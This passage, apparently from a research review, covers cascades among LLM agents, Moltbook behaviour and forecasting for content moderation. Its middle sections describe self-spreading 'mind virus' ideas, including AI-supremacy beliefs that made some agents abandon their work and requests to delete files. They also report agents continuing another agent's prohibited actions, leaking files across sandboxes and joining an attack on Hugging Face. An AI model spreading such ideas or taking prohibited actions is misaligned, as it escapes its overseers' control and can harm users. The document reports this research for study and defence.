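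Earlier researchers had measured one response and applied it to every agent. To imitate this, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measurements into a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post. On the network with hubs, this curve predicted that seeding 1% of agents or fewer would tip the network for any of the posts. The full response function predicted a tipping point between 4% and 13%.

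The average made ordinary agents look much easier to persuade than they were because it gave every number of contacts equal weight. About 71% of agents had three to five contacts. Those with ten or more made up 11% of the network but contributed 94% of the average, and they needed a smaller fraction of their contacts to share. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the typical error by about a third.

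No standard correction would fix this, because the averaged curve can also underestimate sharing. On the sparsest network, it put the chance of an agent sharing the gun post at 45% when one of three contacts had shared it, but the measured figure was 82%. The curve failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents. Anyone who tests agents one at a time before releasing them would therefore need to test them with the numbers of contacts they will have after release.

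Because the seeds were random, the study shows how many early adopters are needed for a cascade on a given network, but not whether some agents make better early adopters than others.

### Whether it matters which agents come first

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) varied which agents came first, though they studied conventions instead of posts. Their 10,000 simulated agents played a game in which two connected agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. The simulation used responses that earlier researchers had measured in four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

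Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers made some of them use the other word permanently. They looked for the smallest share of these committed agents that would switch the whole population to that word in at least half of the runs. On a network with large hubs, the median share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. On a network where agents had more equal numbers of contacts, the figures were much closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%.

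This is probably because well-connected agents play more games. A rough calculation from the averages reported for the first network suggests that the best-connected 3%, a random 16% and the least connected 35% each hold about a sixth of all connections. The population seems to have tipped when committed agents took part in enough of the games, regardless of how many committed agents there were. If posts spread in a similar way, a forecaster should weight early adopters by their number of contacts.

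Results varied widely around these medians. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn some of Llama's conventions, while in 27 of the conditions tested, overturning the convention took at least 95% of the population. Unlike ordinary early adopters, committed agents never change their behaviour. They also have to displace a word that everyone already uses, whereas a new post may have no established rival.

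*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The study measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) changed their stated confidence in a claim after being shown another agent's, then used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final average confidence.

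The choice of model had a much larger effect than the network. In groups of twelve live agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. In the larger simulations, populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims whichever network connected them. With one model, changing only how agents phrased their opinions could also move the final average by as much as 85 points.

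Stubborn agents also had less influence than in the word game. When they made up 10% of the population, they moved its average confidence by at most 15 points, but they often prevented agreement. With one model, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

The two studies gave agents different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Passaro and colleagues' agents scored by matching their partners, so partners that kept using one word could make it worth switching to. Dhayalkar's agents had no reason to match anyone, and they heard from one contact at a time, so they never saw that several contacts agreed. The position of the first agents may therefore matter for behaviour that requires coordination, but much less for opinions that a model drifts towards anyway.

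### Why a bunched start could help among agents

Neither study isolated the effect of clustering, the extent to which an agent's contacts are also linked to one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested this effect in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, using networks of 30 agents and claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which the model could not check.

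The researchers first told single agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim. The chance of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers had accepted and then rising steeply. The number needed depended on who the peers were. For a plausible claim, three professional meteorologists were enough, but more than nine peers were needed if they were known for spreading rumours. Instructions mattered even more. Agents told to be very trusting accepted a claim after one peer had, while those told to be highly sceptical never accepted one.

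The researchers then compared two networks with an average of six contacts per agent. In the clustered network, the agents formed a ring and each was linked to the three nearest on either side. In the random network, the links were random. About 12% of agents accepted the claim at the start. Over 100 runs on each network, an average of 67% of agents accepted it by the end on the ring, compared with 43% on the random network.

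Clustering also helped when Banerjee and Moghaddas used a second model (83% against 65%) and when the claim was about commuting times (62% against 48%).

A simplified version of the ring shows why. Suppose agents accept a claim once two of their contacts have accepted it, and agents 1, 2 and 3 start with it. Agent 4 is linked to all three and agent 5 to two of them, so both accept, and the claim spreads around the ring. If agents 1, 11 and 21 start with it instead, no agent has more than one accepting contact, so the claim doesn't spread.

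Early adoption concentrated in one community could therefore favour spread among AI agents, whereas the most popular hashtags were the least concentrated. The effect on AI agents is an inference, because Banerjee and Moghaddas varied the network, not the position of the seeds. They also used a claim of borderline plausibility, so the outcome was uncertain. Clustering would make little difference to a claim that nearly all agents accept or nearly all reject.

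Agents in the experiment also responded only to the fraction of their contacts who had accepted the claim. If one of six contacts had accepted it, the prompt described this as roughly two out of ten. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that this simplification can distort a cascade, especially on the random network, where the number of contacts varied between agents.

Even if bunching helps a particular claim spread, it might not predict which claims will spread furthest. A forecaster compares many items, and some need less reinforcement than others. Agents with few contacts often shared the gun post after only one contact had, so an item like it could appear in many communities early on. Scattered early adopters might then indicate the most contagious items, as they did for hashtags. Testing this would require releasing many different items from both bunched and scattered seeds, which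 none of these experiments did.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that, for claims near the limit of what the agents would accept, runs under identical conditions could end with most agents accepting the claim or with few accepting it. The music-market experiments had shown similar unpredictability in people, but these agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so differences in taste can't explain the result. That leaves chance in which agents started with the claim, how the network formed and what each agent decided.

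Beliefs were also harder to remove than to establish. In another test, the researchers gradually increased the share of permanent believers from zero to 40%, then reduced it to zero again. The other agents could accept or abandon the claim at every step. Establishing an implausible claim took a substantial share of permanent believers, but once the whole network had accepted it, the other agents kept accepting it after the permanent believers were gone.

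But the agents never received evidence against the claim. Each believer's prompt included its current belief and the number of peers who still shared it. The result shows that a consensus can persist without the agents that created it, but not that it would survive a correction.

### Ideas that lead agents to pass them on

Agents in these experiments could only answer a question. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools to write files and message one another, then studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to spread them.

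In the first setting, six agents worked together on a coding project and one of them started with the idea. Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents running on most of the models tested. An idea about AI supremacy over humans spread with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that adopted it abandoned their coding work, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

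Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. When the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to pass the idea to everyone else, few agents adopted it. The idea usually failed at that second step, so an early count of one adopter out of one contact would have shown 100% adoption despite the poor final result.

The second setting was a chain of brief meetings, each between two agents. After each meeting, the agents lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files, so an idea could reach another agent only if it had been written down. Some ideas were beliefs, while others were requests to take an action, ranging from a nuisance to deleting files.

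For the requests, the first agent passed the idea on in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the idea in the file containing their standing instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. At 55%, an agent that met two others would pass the idea to 1.1 of them on average, just enough for the cascade to keep growing.

The average rate for these requests dropped slightly at the second step and then stayed roughly constant, so an observer could have predicted the later steps fairly well from the first few. But the researchers had selected these requests because they spread well, so the result doesn't show how often early success continues in general.

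Early success was a less reliable predictor for beliefs. Many that survived two steps intact lost their original content over ten. In one case, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into general encouragement for agents to treat one another as real. Some of these diluted messages continued to spread as well as before, so the number of transmissions alone would not have been enough to detect that the original belief had disappeared.

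The most effective protection was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions. It stopped the spread almost completely, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop ideas that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded other agents to remove the idea from their files.

Other conditions gave weaker protection. Agents with tasks often got distracted and didn't pass the idea on, and agents were more suspicious of messages that seemed to come from a social network. The researchers also built a simulated version of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where each idea had to compete with unrelated posts. Ideas failed to spread there through posts alone. One version spread moderately well, but it relied partly on conventional malware.

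More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. In the chain, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the requests even when their own instructions contained them from the start.

### An epidemic account of unsafe behaviour

An agent can also pick up unsafe behaviour from another agent's unfinished work, without any message urging it to spread an idea. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe in epidemic terms how this could turn one agent's mistake into a collective failure. In their account, an agent starts misbehaving by itself, others take up the behaviour, and some recover or get cut off from the rest.

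In a large enough system, a rare mistake will probably happen at least once, just as an account that posts enough videos will probably have one go viral. If 100,000 independent decisions each have a one in 100,000 chance of starting unsafe behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

As with retweets, an outbreak can keep growing only if each case leads to more than one other on average. That average depends on how many agents a misbehaving agent reaches before it stops and how likely each of them is to copy it. If each has a 40% chance of copying it, an agent that reaches three others causes 1.2 new cases on average, which is enough, while one that reaches two causes only 0.8.

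Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents take up unsafe behaviour, using 20 simulated workplace scenarios. In their main test of four models, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When they inherited another agent's unsafe work and were told to continue, they did so in 40% to 95% of cases.

These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agents received the same harmful request directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, complied with 40% of direct requests but took the prohibited action in 85% of cases when it inherited the work. Tests that measure only whether an agent refuses a direct harmful request could therefore miss how easily it would join in with other agents.

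There were too few normal tasks to measure how rarely unsafe behaviour starts, because even a model with no failures in 20 tasks could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also had a model with weakened safeguards produce the unsafe work, then inserted it into each agent's history. They did not test whether an agent would produce such work unprompted, pass it to another agent and start a cascade.

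Wu and colleagues found that information could pass between supposedly separate agents. In one common testing setup, a program running in one agent's environment could read a file from another's, and disabling the network closed this route. They also propose training agents to question inherited plans and quarantining those that misbehave, but they haven't tested whether these measures would stop an outbreak.

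An incident earlier in 2026 shows why the question matters and why it is hard to answer from observation. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, cited by Wu and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could have learned about the board from one another, found it independently, or received the same information in their tasks. Counting the first agents to use the board wouldn't show whether its use spread from agent to agent.

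### How far the results apply to deployed agents

Most of these experiments used small models, small groups or very simple prompts. Baumann and Starnini's agents all ran on the same seven-billion-parameter model, and Banerjee and Moghaddas's networks had only 30 agents. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, used just three. Preferences for particular ways of reasoning faded when Liu's agents formed a chain and grew stronger when each could influence the other two, but we can't learn much about communities from three agents.

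Agents' memory could also change the results. In the earlier example, an agent with a 0.2 chance of sharing at the first exposure and a 0.5 chance at the second had a 0.6 chance overall. This assumes that declining once doesn't affect the second decision. If an agent remembered its first answer and always repeated it, its overall chance would stay at 0.2. Baumann and Starnini's formula would then overestimate how much repeated exposure helps a post spread.

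Measuring more realistic agents would take far more queries, because the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the largest number of contacts. Covering agents with ten times as many contacts would take about a hundred times as many queries, or some 200 million per post. Researchers would also have to measure agents with different models, instructions or memories separately.

Larger models aren't necessarily more resistant to misinformation. In Dhayalkar's simulations, populations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model came to accept false claims that populations of the three-billion-parameter version rejected.

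## What spread among AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. The site's rules allow people only to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer.

The rush of activity was short. About 124,000 agents posted or commented in the peak week, but the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). By early October, agents were publishing roughly 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents were joining daily. Half of all comments from the first 60 days had appeared by day 9, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar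 and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report from March that Meta had bought the site. Most research covers the first few weeks, so it may not describe the quieter site that remains.

### Cascades of repeated phrases

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched for cascades among the 90,704 agents active between 28 January and 20 February. They counted a cascade whenever a phrase of two to five words appeared in posts by at least two agents, and treated the earliest post as its start. They found 10,323 cascades, of which 10,000 (97%) were textual, 317 concerned skills (instruction files that give an agent a new ability) and six were behavioural. Yee and Koh assigned these types according to the submolt where the first post appeared, so the six behavioural cascades don't show that agents copied one another's actions.

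The round figure of 10,000 suggests that the search stopped at a limit. Yee and Koh counted about 8.6 million adoptions, or roughly 830 per cascade on average. With an average that high, the smallest cascade would have had about 300 adoptions if every cascade followed the power law they fitted. The sample may therefore consist of very common phrases and leave out nearly all those that failed to catch on.

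The exponent of that power law was 2.57, which implies that half of the cascades that reach size k stop before 2^(1/1.57) × k, or about 1.56k, compared with 2k if the exponent were 2. Of the phrases that reach 1,000 adoptions, half would stop before about 1,560 and one in 37 would reach 10,000, compared with one in ten if the exponent were 2. A forecaster could be right about 66% of the time by always predicting that a Moltbook cascade would not double.

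Comments show a similar pattern. De Marzo and colleagues fitted an exponent of 2.22 to posts with at least 100 comments, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 in earlier research on Reddit. Very large discussions therefore seem to be rarer relative to large ones on Moltbook than on Reddit. The comparison is rough because another kind of curve fitted the Moltbook data better over the full eight months.

### Why a shared phrase may not have spread

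Two agents can use the same phrase because they read the same instructions. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 17.2% of early posts referred to an agent's owner in terms such as "my human". The site's instruction file used that phrase in its suggested topics for posts. Anyone who measured spread by matching phrases would count these posts as a large cascade, even if no agent had picked up the phrase from another.

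Automated posting causes the same problem. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of posts in the first month contained fixed-format commands to trade or create a token called mbc-20. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 such posts, 96% of that day's total. Some owners may have heard about the token from other people and then set their agents to create it, in which case it spread among people.

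Papadopoulos and colleagues looked more directly for ideas passing between agents. They removed posts that mentioned the token, then searched the rest for messages that asked readers to pass them on. They found about 2,000, from only about 400 authors. Some groups of similar posts looked like successful cascades at first, but one agent or a few had written most of the posts in each group. When those agents stopped, new posts soon stopped too. The most prominent example advertised a submolt called askmoltys and included a block of text for other agents to copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that spread from agent to agent "seems non-existent". Their search covered only explicit requests to spread a message, so it could have missed subtler copying.

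Phrase matching can also miss real copying. An agent that adopts another's way of organising its files, for example, may describe it in different words or not mention it at all.

### What repeated exposure did

Yee and Koh tested whether agents were more likely to use a phrase after more exposures to it. In their first model, each exposure raised the odds of adoption, but by less each time, from 38% for the first to 21% for the tenth. They call this diminishing returns and contrast it with complex contagion, in which adoption should accelerate with more exposures.

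But the probability of adoption can rise faster even when the odds rise more slowly. If the model counts exposures one at a time, its coefficients imply a 0.8% chance of adoption with no exposures, 3.2% after five, 8.8% after ten and 22% after twenty. The second five exposures add more than twice as much as the first five, and the gain from each exposure begins to shrink only after about a dozen. This makes the result more similar than it first appears to the threshold-like adoption that Baumann and Starnini measured in experiments.

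Even if each exposure did add less than the one before, individual agents could still have thresholds. For example, 50 out of 100 agents might adopt a phrase after one exposure, another 30 after two and the remaining 20 after three. Each exposure would then add fewer adopters, although every agent adopts after a fixed number of exposures.

Yee and Koh's second model, by contrast, associated each further exposure to a phrase with a 47% lower rate of adoption. It estimated how soon agents first used a phrase, in a random sample of 100 cascades. The lower rate may be because the most receptive agents adopt a phrase early, leaving the reluctant ones to accumulate exposures. Exposure is also an estimate, because the public data show what agents wrote but not what they read. The two models' results conflict on whether exposure increases adoption at all, so the archive offers little evidence for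 either simple or complex contagion.

### Fading attention and changing hubs

Attention to posts on Moltbook fades much as it does among people. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage growth in a post's total comments every half hour. This growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter. The fitted curve was somewhat steeper and implies that a ten-hour-old post grows about a seventeenth as fast as a one-hour-old post, compared with a tenth under exact inverse proportion. The pattern was similar for posts from each month between February and August, which suggests that it wasn't just a feature of the launch.

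The analysis left out posts with 100 comments or more, which made up 0.49% of posts but received about 62% of comments. These posts may fade differently. Agents could also produce a similar curve without losing interest as people do. If they mostly read whatever is at the top of a feed, older posts will fade as newer ones replace them.

Agents' upvotes follow comments less closely than people's do. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has about six times as many. One Moltbook post had 99,463 comments, by the site's own count, and two upvotes. A forecaster would therefore have to decide whether "viral" means widely discussed or widely upvoted.

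If a few agents were reliably influential, a forecaster could watch for them among a post's first commenters. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found a core of 0.9% of agents that held a large share of the connections in the comment network. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) mapped the network separately for each day and found that the most central agents kept changing. Both findings can be true, because agents that are busy on different days can look like a lasting core when all the days are combined.

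An account may also be well connected just because it comments a lot. One account in Sodano and colleagues' data wrote more than 120,000 comments. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) ranked accounts by how widely they commented on popular authors, and separately by how much attention they drew from accounts that did so. The top twenties of the two rankings had no accounts in common.

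Li, Li and Zhou also found little sign that agents changed in response to one another. After an agent commented on a post, the agent's next twenty posts were no more similar to that post than its previous twenty. Agents didn't move towards the subjects of their own most upvoted posts either.

Feng and colleagues found that, among agents with more upvotes, more than half of an agent's posts typically came after its most upvoted one. They interpret this as a response to the reward, but it is weak evidence that upvotes made agents post more. An agent whose second post out of ten happened to get the most votes would have 80% of its posts after it, even if it kept posting at the same rate. The result is also compatible with the finding that upvotes didn't change the subjects agents posted about.

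### Early adopters on a timer

Agents visit Moltbook largely because they are scheduled to. Once an owner installs the Moltbook skill, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site and follows its steps, which include reading the feed and perhaps commenting. The interval in the instructions was originally four hours and was shortened to 30 minutes on 5 February.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post, if there was one, typically arrived within 55 seconds. A classifier labelled about 65% of comments as having no argumentative connection to what they were replying to. Agents' stated interests also explained little of what they commented on. Feng and colleagues measured how similar comments and posts were to agents' descriptions of themselves. Only 11% of comments and 5.8% of posts passed a similarity cut-off that 5% of random pairings would pass.

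Agents' behaviour changed after their instructions did, which is some evidence that the instructions drive it. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. An earlier rule limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and their average first-day activity fell by 88%. That larger drop is harder to interpret because the rule took effect on 8 February, and 73,750 agents made their first post the next day, when nearly all posts were token commands. Many of those agents might never have commented even without the rule.

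When agents check the feed on a timer, who becomes an early adopter depends partly on chance. Suppose 10,000 agents check every 30 minutes at staggered times, and 1% of those that see a new post comment on it. The post gets a comment about every 18 seconds and reaches fifty after 15 minutes. The first fifty commenters are the agents whose timers happened to go off first and who then decided to comment.

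These agents are in one way a better sample than a person's followers, because their timers are unrelated to their interests. If another post draws comments from 2% of agents, it reaches fifty comments twice as fast as the first, so early speed could still indicate appeal. Speed is a much weaker sign of appeal if agents comment mainly to complete a checklist. It also depends on the schedule. With the original four-hour interval, the first post would have taken two hours to reach fifty comments with the same appeal.

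The number of communities among the early commenters may mostly reflect who saw the post, as it may on a ranked feed. On Moltbook, those were the agents active at the time.

Timers can't explain all the quick replies. A tenth of first comments arrived within six seconds, which suggests that some accounts used scripts to watch for new posts. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the four accounts to a single operator. If that is right, a count of the first commenters that day would often have included the same person several times.

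### The people behind the famous posts

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to have founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and declared hostility to humanity. Its fame spread among people, who shared screenshots of these posts on other sites. According to an investigation that Li cites, some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

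Li tried to find out whether agents or people had started six of these trends. Li assumed that an agent posts at regular intervals when it runs on a timer and at irregular intervals when a person prompts it. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous and 55% as under human influence.

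None of the six trends began with a clearly autonomous account. Li found strong signs of human origin in four of them:

- Claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted irregularly.
- Manifestos against humanity began with an account that Li couldn't classify. They fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

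The site's instructions had suggested the "my human" posts, and the evidence on claims of a secret language was mixed.

But irregular timing is a poor test of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts posted or commented irregularly, often in bursts too fast for a person. The schedule change on 5 February also fell within Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for one week and every 30 minutes for the next would score 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

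Li's check on the method is also unclear, because Li reports in one place that accounts under human influence returned first after the shutdown and in another that autonomous accounts did. The timing evidence therefore doesn't prove that people wrote the famous posts, but it does show that we can't safely assume agents came up with the ideas and spread them by themselves.

Other evidence shows that people could easily have been involved. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Most of those agents probably never posted, since De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 active ones by October. The news site 404 Media reported that a security flaw also let people post as any agent.

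### Risky instructions and objections

Agents on Moltbook often tell one another what to do. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found instruction-like language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. They searched for words and phrases like "run", "should" and "how to", so the figure includes harmless advice and isn't a count of dangerous posts.

Posts with this language drew a higher proportion of replies that warned against something and a slightly lower proportion that expressed support. Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents regulate one another. But they identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which might appear in any discussion of computer security. They had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions, so the study can't show whether risky behaviour spread or whether the warnings stopped it.

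Some agents objected to the flood of token posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 34% of them were complaints. One agent said its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of computer-readable text.

Agents opposed harmful content much less with votes than with words. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts with the most such content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents may therefore criticise something without making it less visible.

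A site rule seemed to have more effect than complaints, though it may explain only a small part of the decline in cryptocurrency posts. After Moltbook's instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt on 14 February, such posts fell there by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to about 4,200. But other posts also fell sharply, so the share about cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

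### A test that the public archive would allow

No published study appears to have forecast a Moltbook post's success from its first adopters. In the closest result, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma, a score based on votes, was the best predictor of whether a post got any response. If they measured karma at the end of the study period, it would include votes for the posts they were trying to predict.

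Researchers could test this properly with existing data. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) released 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days, including who replied to whom. The Moltbook Observatory Archive, which Yee and Koh used, is still collecting data, so researchers could extend the test to later months.

Moltbook has no direct equivalent of a retweet, and the public data don't show who voted for a post. The simplest adoption to count is therefore an agent's first comment on a post. Fifty commenters would be too high a starting point, because the median post with any comments has only two. A test could instead begin when a post has ten different commenters and work as follows:

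1. Remove token posts and accounts that clearly run on scripts.
2. Use comments from an earlier period to sort agents into communities.
3. For each new post, record how long it took to reach ten commenters and how evenly they were spread across communities.
4. Compare that spread with random groups of ten agents that were active in the same half hour.
5. Predict which posts will be in the top 10% for additional commenters over the following week, using only earlier posts to train the model.

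The choice of network in the second step would matter a lot. When Price and colleagues linked agents that had posted in the same submolts, one community contained 7,291 of 9,999 agents. Most early commenters on any post would belong to that community, so the measure would hardly vary between posts. When they linked agents that had commented on each other's posts, they found 56 communities, the largest with 1,791 of about 14,000 agents.

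The schedule change on 5 February would provide a second test. Researchers could use posts from before the change to train two models, one on early speed and one on communities, and then test both on later posts. If the speed model failed, its predictions had probably depended on the agents' old schedule.

This would still test which posts attract comments, not which behaviours agents copy. To study copying, researchers could track how skills spread, since installing one changes what an agent can do. They would need records of when each agent installed a skill and where it found the skill, which public posts and comments don't provide.

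## What forecasts can and cannot do for monitoring harmful outputs

A forecast of how far a harmful AI-generated video will spread is useful only to someone who can find the video early, check it and limit its audience in time. Few organisations can do all three alone, because the company whose model made the video and the platform where it spreads have different information about it.

### Who can see an output and who can see it spread

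An AI developer can see what users ask for and what its model produces, but it usually can't track a video once the user downloads it. A platform records every view and share, but it may not know that AI made a video, or which tool was used. Outside researchers see samples of public posts, which have become harder to get. X withdrew its free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

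Platforms can identify where a file came from by its provenance marks, which AI tools attach as machine-readable data or hide in the image as a watermark. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well platforms use these marks. In September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-generated. Each platform labelled every file made with its own company's tools but often missed files made with other companies' tools. TikTok and YouTube, for example, labelled none of the files from OpenAI's models.

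The platforms also stripped most of the marks, so a video downloaded from one site and posted on another may arrive without them. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read. A developer may therefore be able to recognise a video its own model made after it has spread, even if the platform can't.

Labels were rarer on real posts about sensitive subjects. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and identified 43 as deepfakes, or fakes realistic enough to pass as genuine. Only 14 (33%) had an AI label. The deepfakes in the wider sample had a median of 160,000 views, so many had reached a large audience by the time the researchers found them.

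The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. A keynote speaker quoted by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* called this helpful but imperfect. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape posts from the platforms because the official research tools leave out AI labels. Access to X may improve soon. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and data-access duties and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

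Developers and platforms could also share what they know. If a developer told a platform that fifty differently worded posts came from one user's prompts, the platform could count them as one item. Schroeder and colleagues propose a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence about AI campaigns and publish verified reports. Such sharing would still miss campaigns that use downloaded models.

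### Why most warnings would be false alarms

Suppose a platform receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, go viral. A forecast that catches 70% of the viral posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 7,000 correct flags and 49,500 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be right. It would also miss 3,000 viral posts.

Even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms, because posts that don't go viral outnumber those that do by 99 to one. If "viral" meant the top 0.1% instead, the same error rates would give 700 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms per million posts, so about one flag in 72 would be correct.

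Most viral posts are also harmless. If one in fifty is harmful, the 7,000 correct flags include 140 harmful posts, and reviewers would have to open about 400 flagged posts to find each one.

The platform can avoid much of this work by checking posts for harm before forecasting which will go viral. Suppose a perfect filter picks out the harmful posts, which make up 2% of the million and go viral as often as other posts. The forecast would then flag only 1,130 posts, and 140 of them, still about one in eight, would go viral. But every flagged post would be harmful, so a false alarm would only mean that reviewers dealt with a less urgent post first.

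Waiting also helps, because posts that have reached fifty shares are more likely to go viral than new ones. If 10% of posts with fifty shares go viral, the same forecast applied to 10,000 of them gives 700 correct flags and 450 false alarms, so about three in five flags are right. But fifty people will have shared each post before it can be flagged.

X uses a related kind of forecast in Community Notes, which has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, which the paper's own team runs. To save effort, the system predicts which posts will get a note that raters find helpful, using each post's text, author and early engagement. In June 2026 it discarded 83% of the 682,889 posts in its largest feed, including about a quarter of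 those that got a helpful note from a human writer.

### How expected reach changes the review queue

Large platforms have AI remove clear violations and send doubtful posts to human reviewers. A forecast can help decide which of those posts the reviewers see first, while the reviewers decide what happens to them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at Meta, lists three ways that platforms rank posts for review. One ranks posts by the probability that they violate the platform's policies. The other two multiply that probability by a post's recent views or by its predicted future views.

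None of these rules considers how bad the violation would be. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure that does, called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The invented posts below show how much the choice of rule matters. The last two columns show the formula's result multiplied by the chance of a violation, first with a constant of zero and then with 10,000.

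| Post | Future views | Chance of violation | Severity | Score, constant 0 | Score, constant 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake prize giveaway | 300,000 | 90% | 1 | 270,000 | 279,000 |
| False claim that polling stations have closed | 40,000 | 50% | 20 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Fake nude image of a pupil | 60 | 80% | 100 | 4,800 | 804,800 |

The giveaway ranks first if the platform uses probability alone or probability times views, but the polling claim ranks first once severity is included. Because so few people will see the fake nude, it ranks first only when the constant is large. The constant therefore represents how much a platform cares about harm that doesn't depend on an audience.

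Forecasts can also lead reviewers to act too soon. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, scaled here to thousands of views, one harmful text post and one harmful video arrive each round, and a reviewer can remove one post per round. A text post gets 2,000 views a round for five rounds. A video gets 3,000 views in its first round, then has an even chance of getting no more views or getting 6,000 a round for four more rounds.

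A new video has more expected views than a new text post, 15,000 against 10,000, so a reviewer who follows the forecast always removes the video. Every text post then stays up, and the content that remains gets an average of 10,000 views a round. If the reviewer instead leaves each video up for one round and removes only those that start to spread quickly, the reviewer also has time to remove half of the text posts. The average then falls to 8,000 views a round.

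Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking rule that adds a post's recent views to its predicted future views, but caps the prediction so that posts with a small chance of enormous reach don't crowd out the rest. In simulations with real view histories from YouTube and invented probabilities of violation, the rule prevented as many harmful views as existing rules while using 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. This modest change in how forecasts are used would save many hours for a team with thousands of reviewers.

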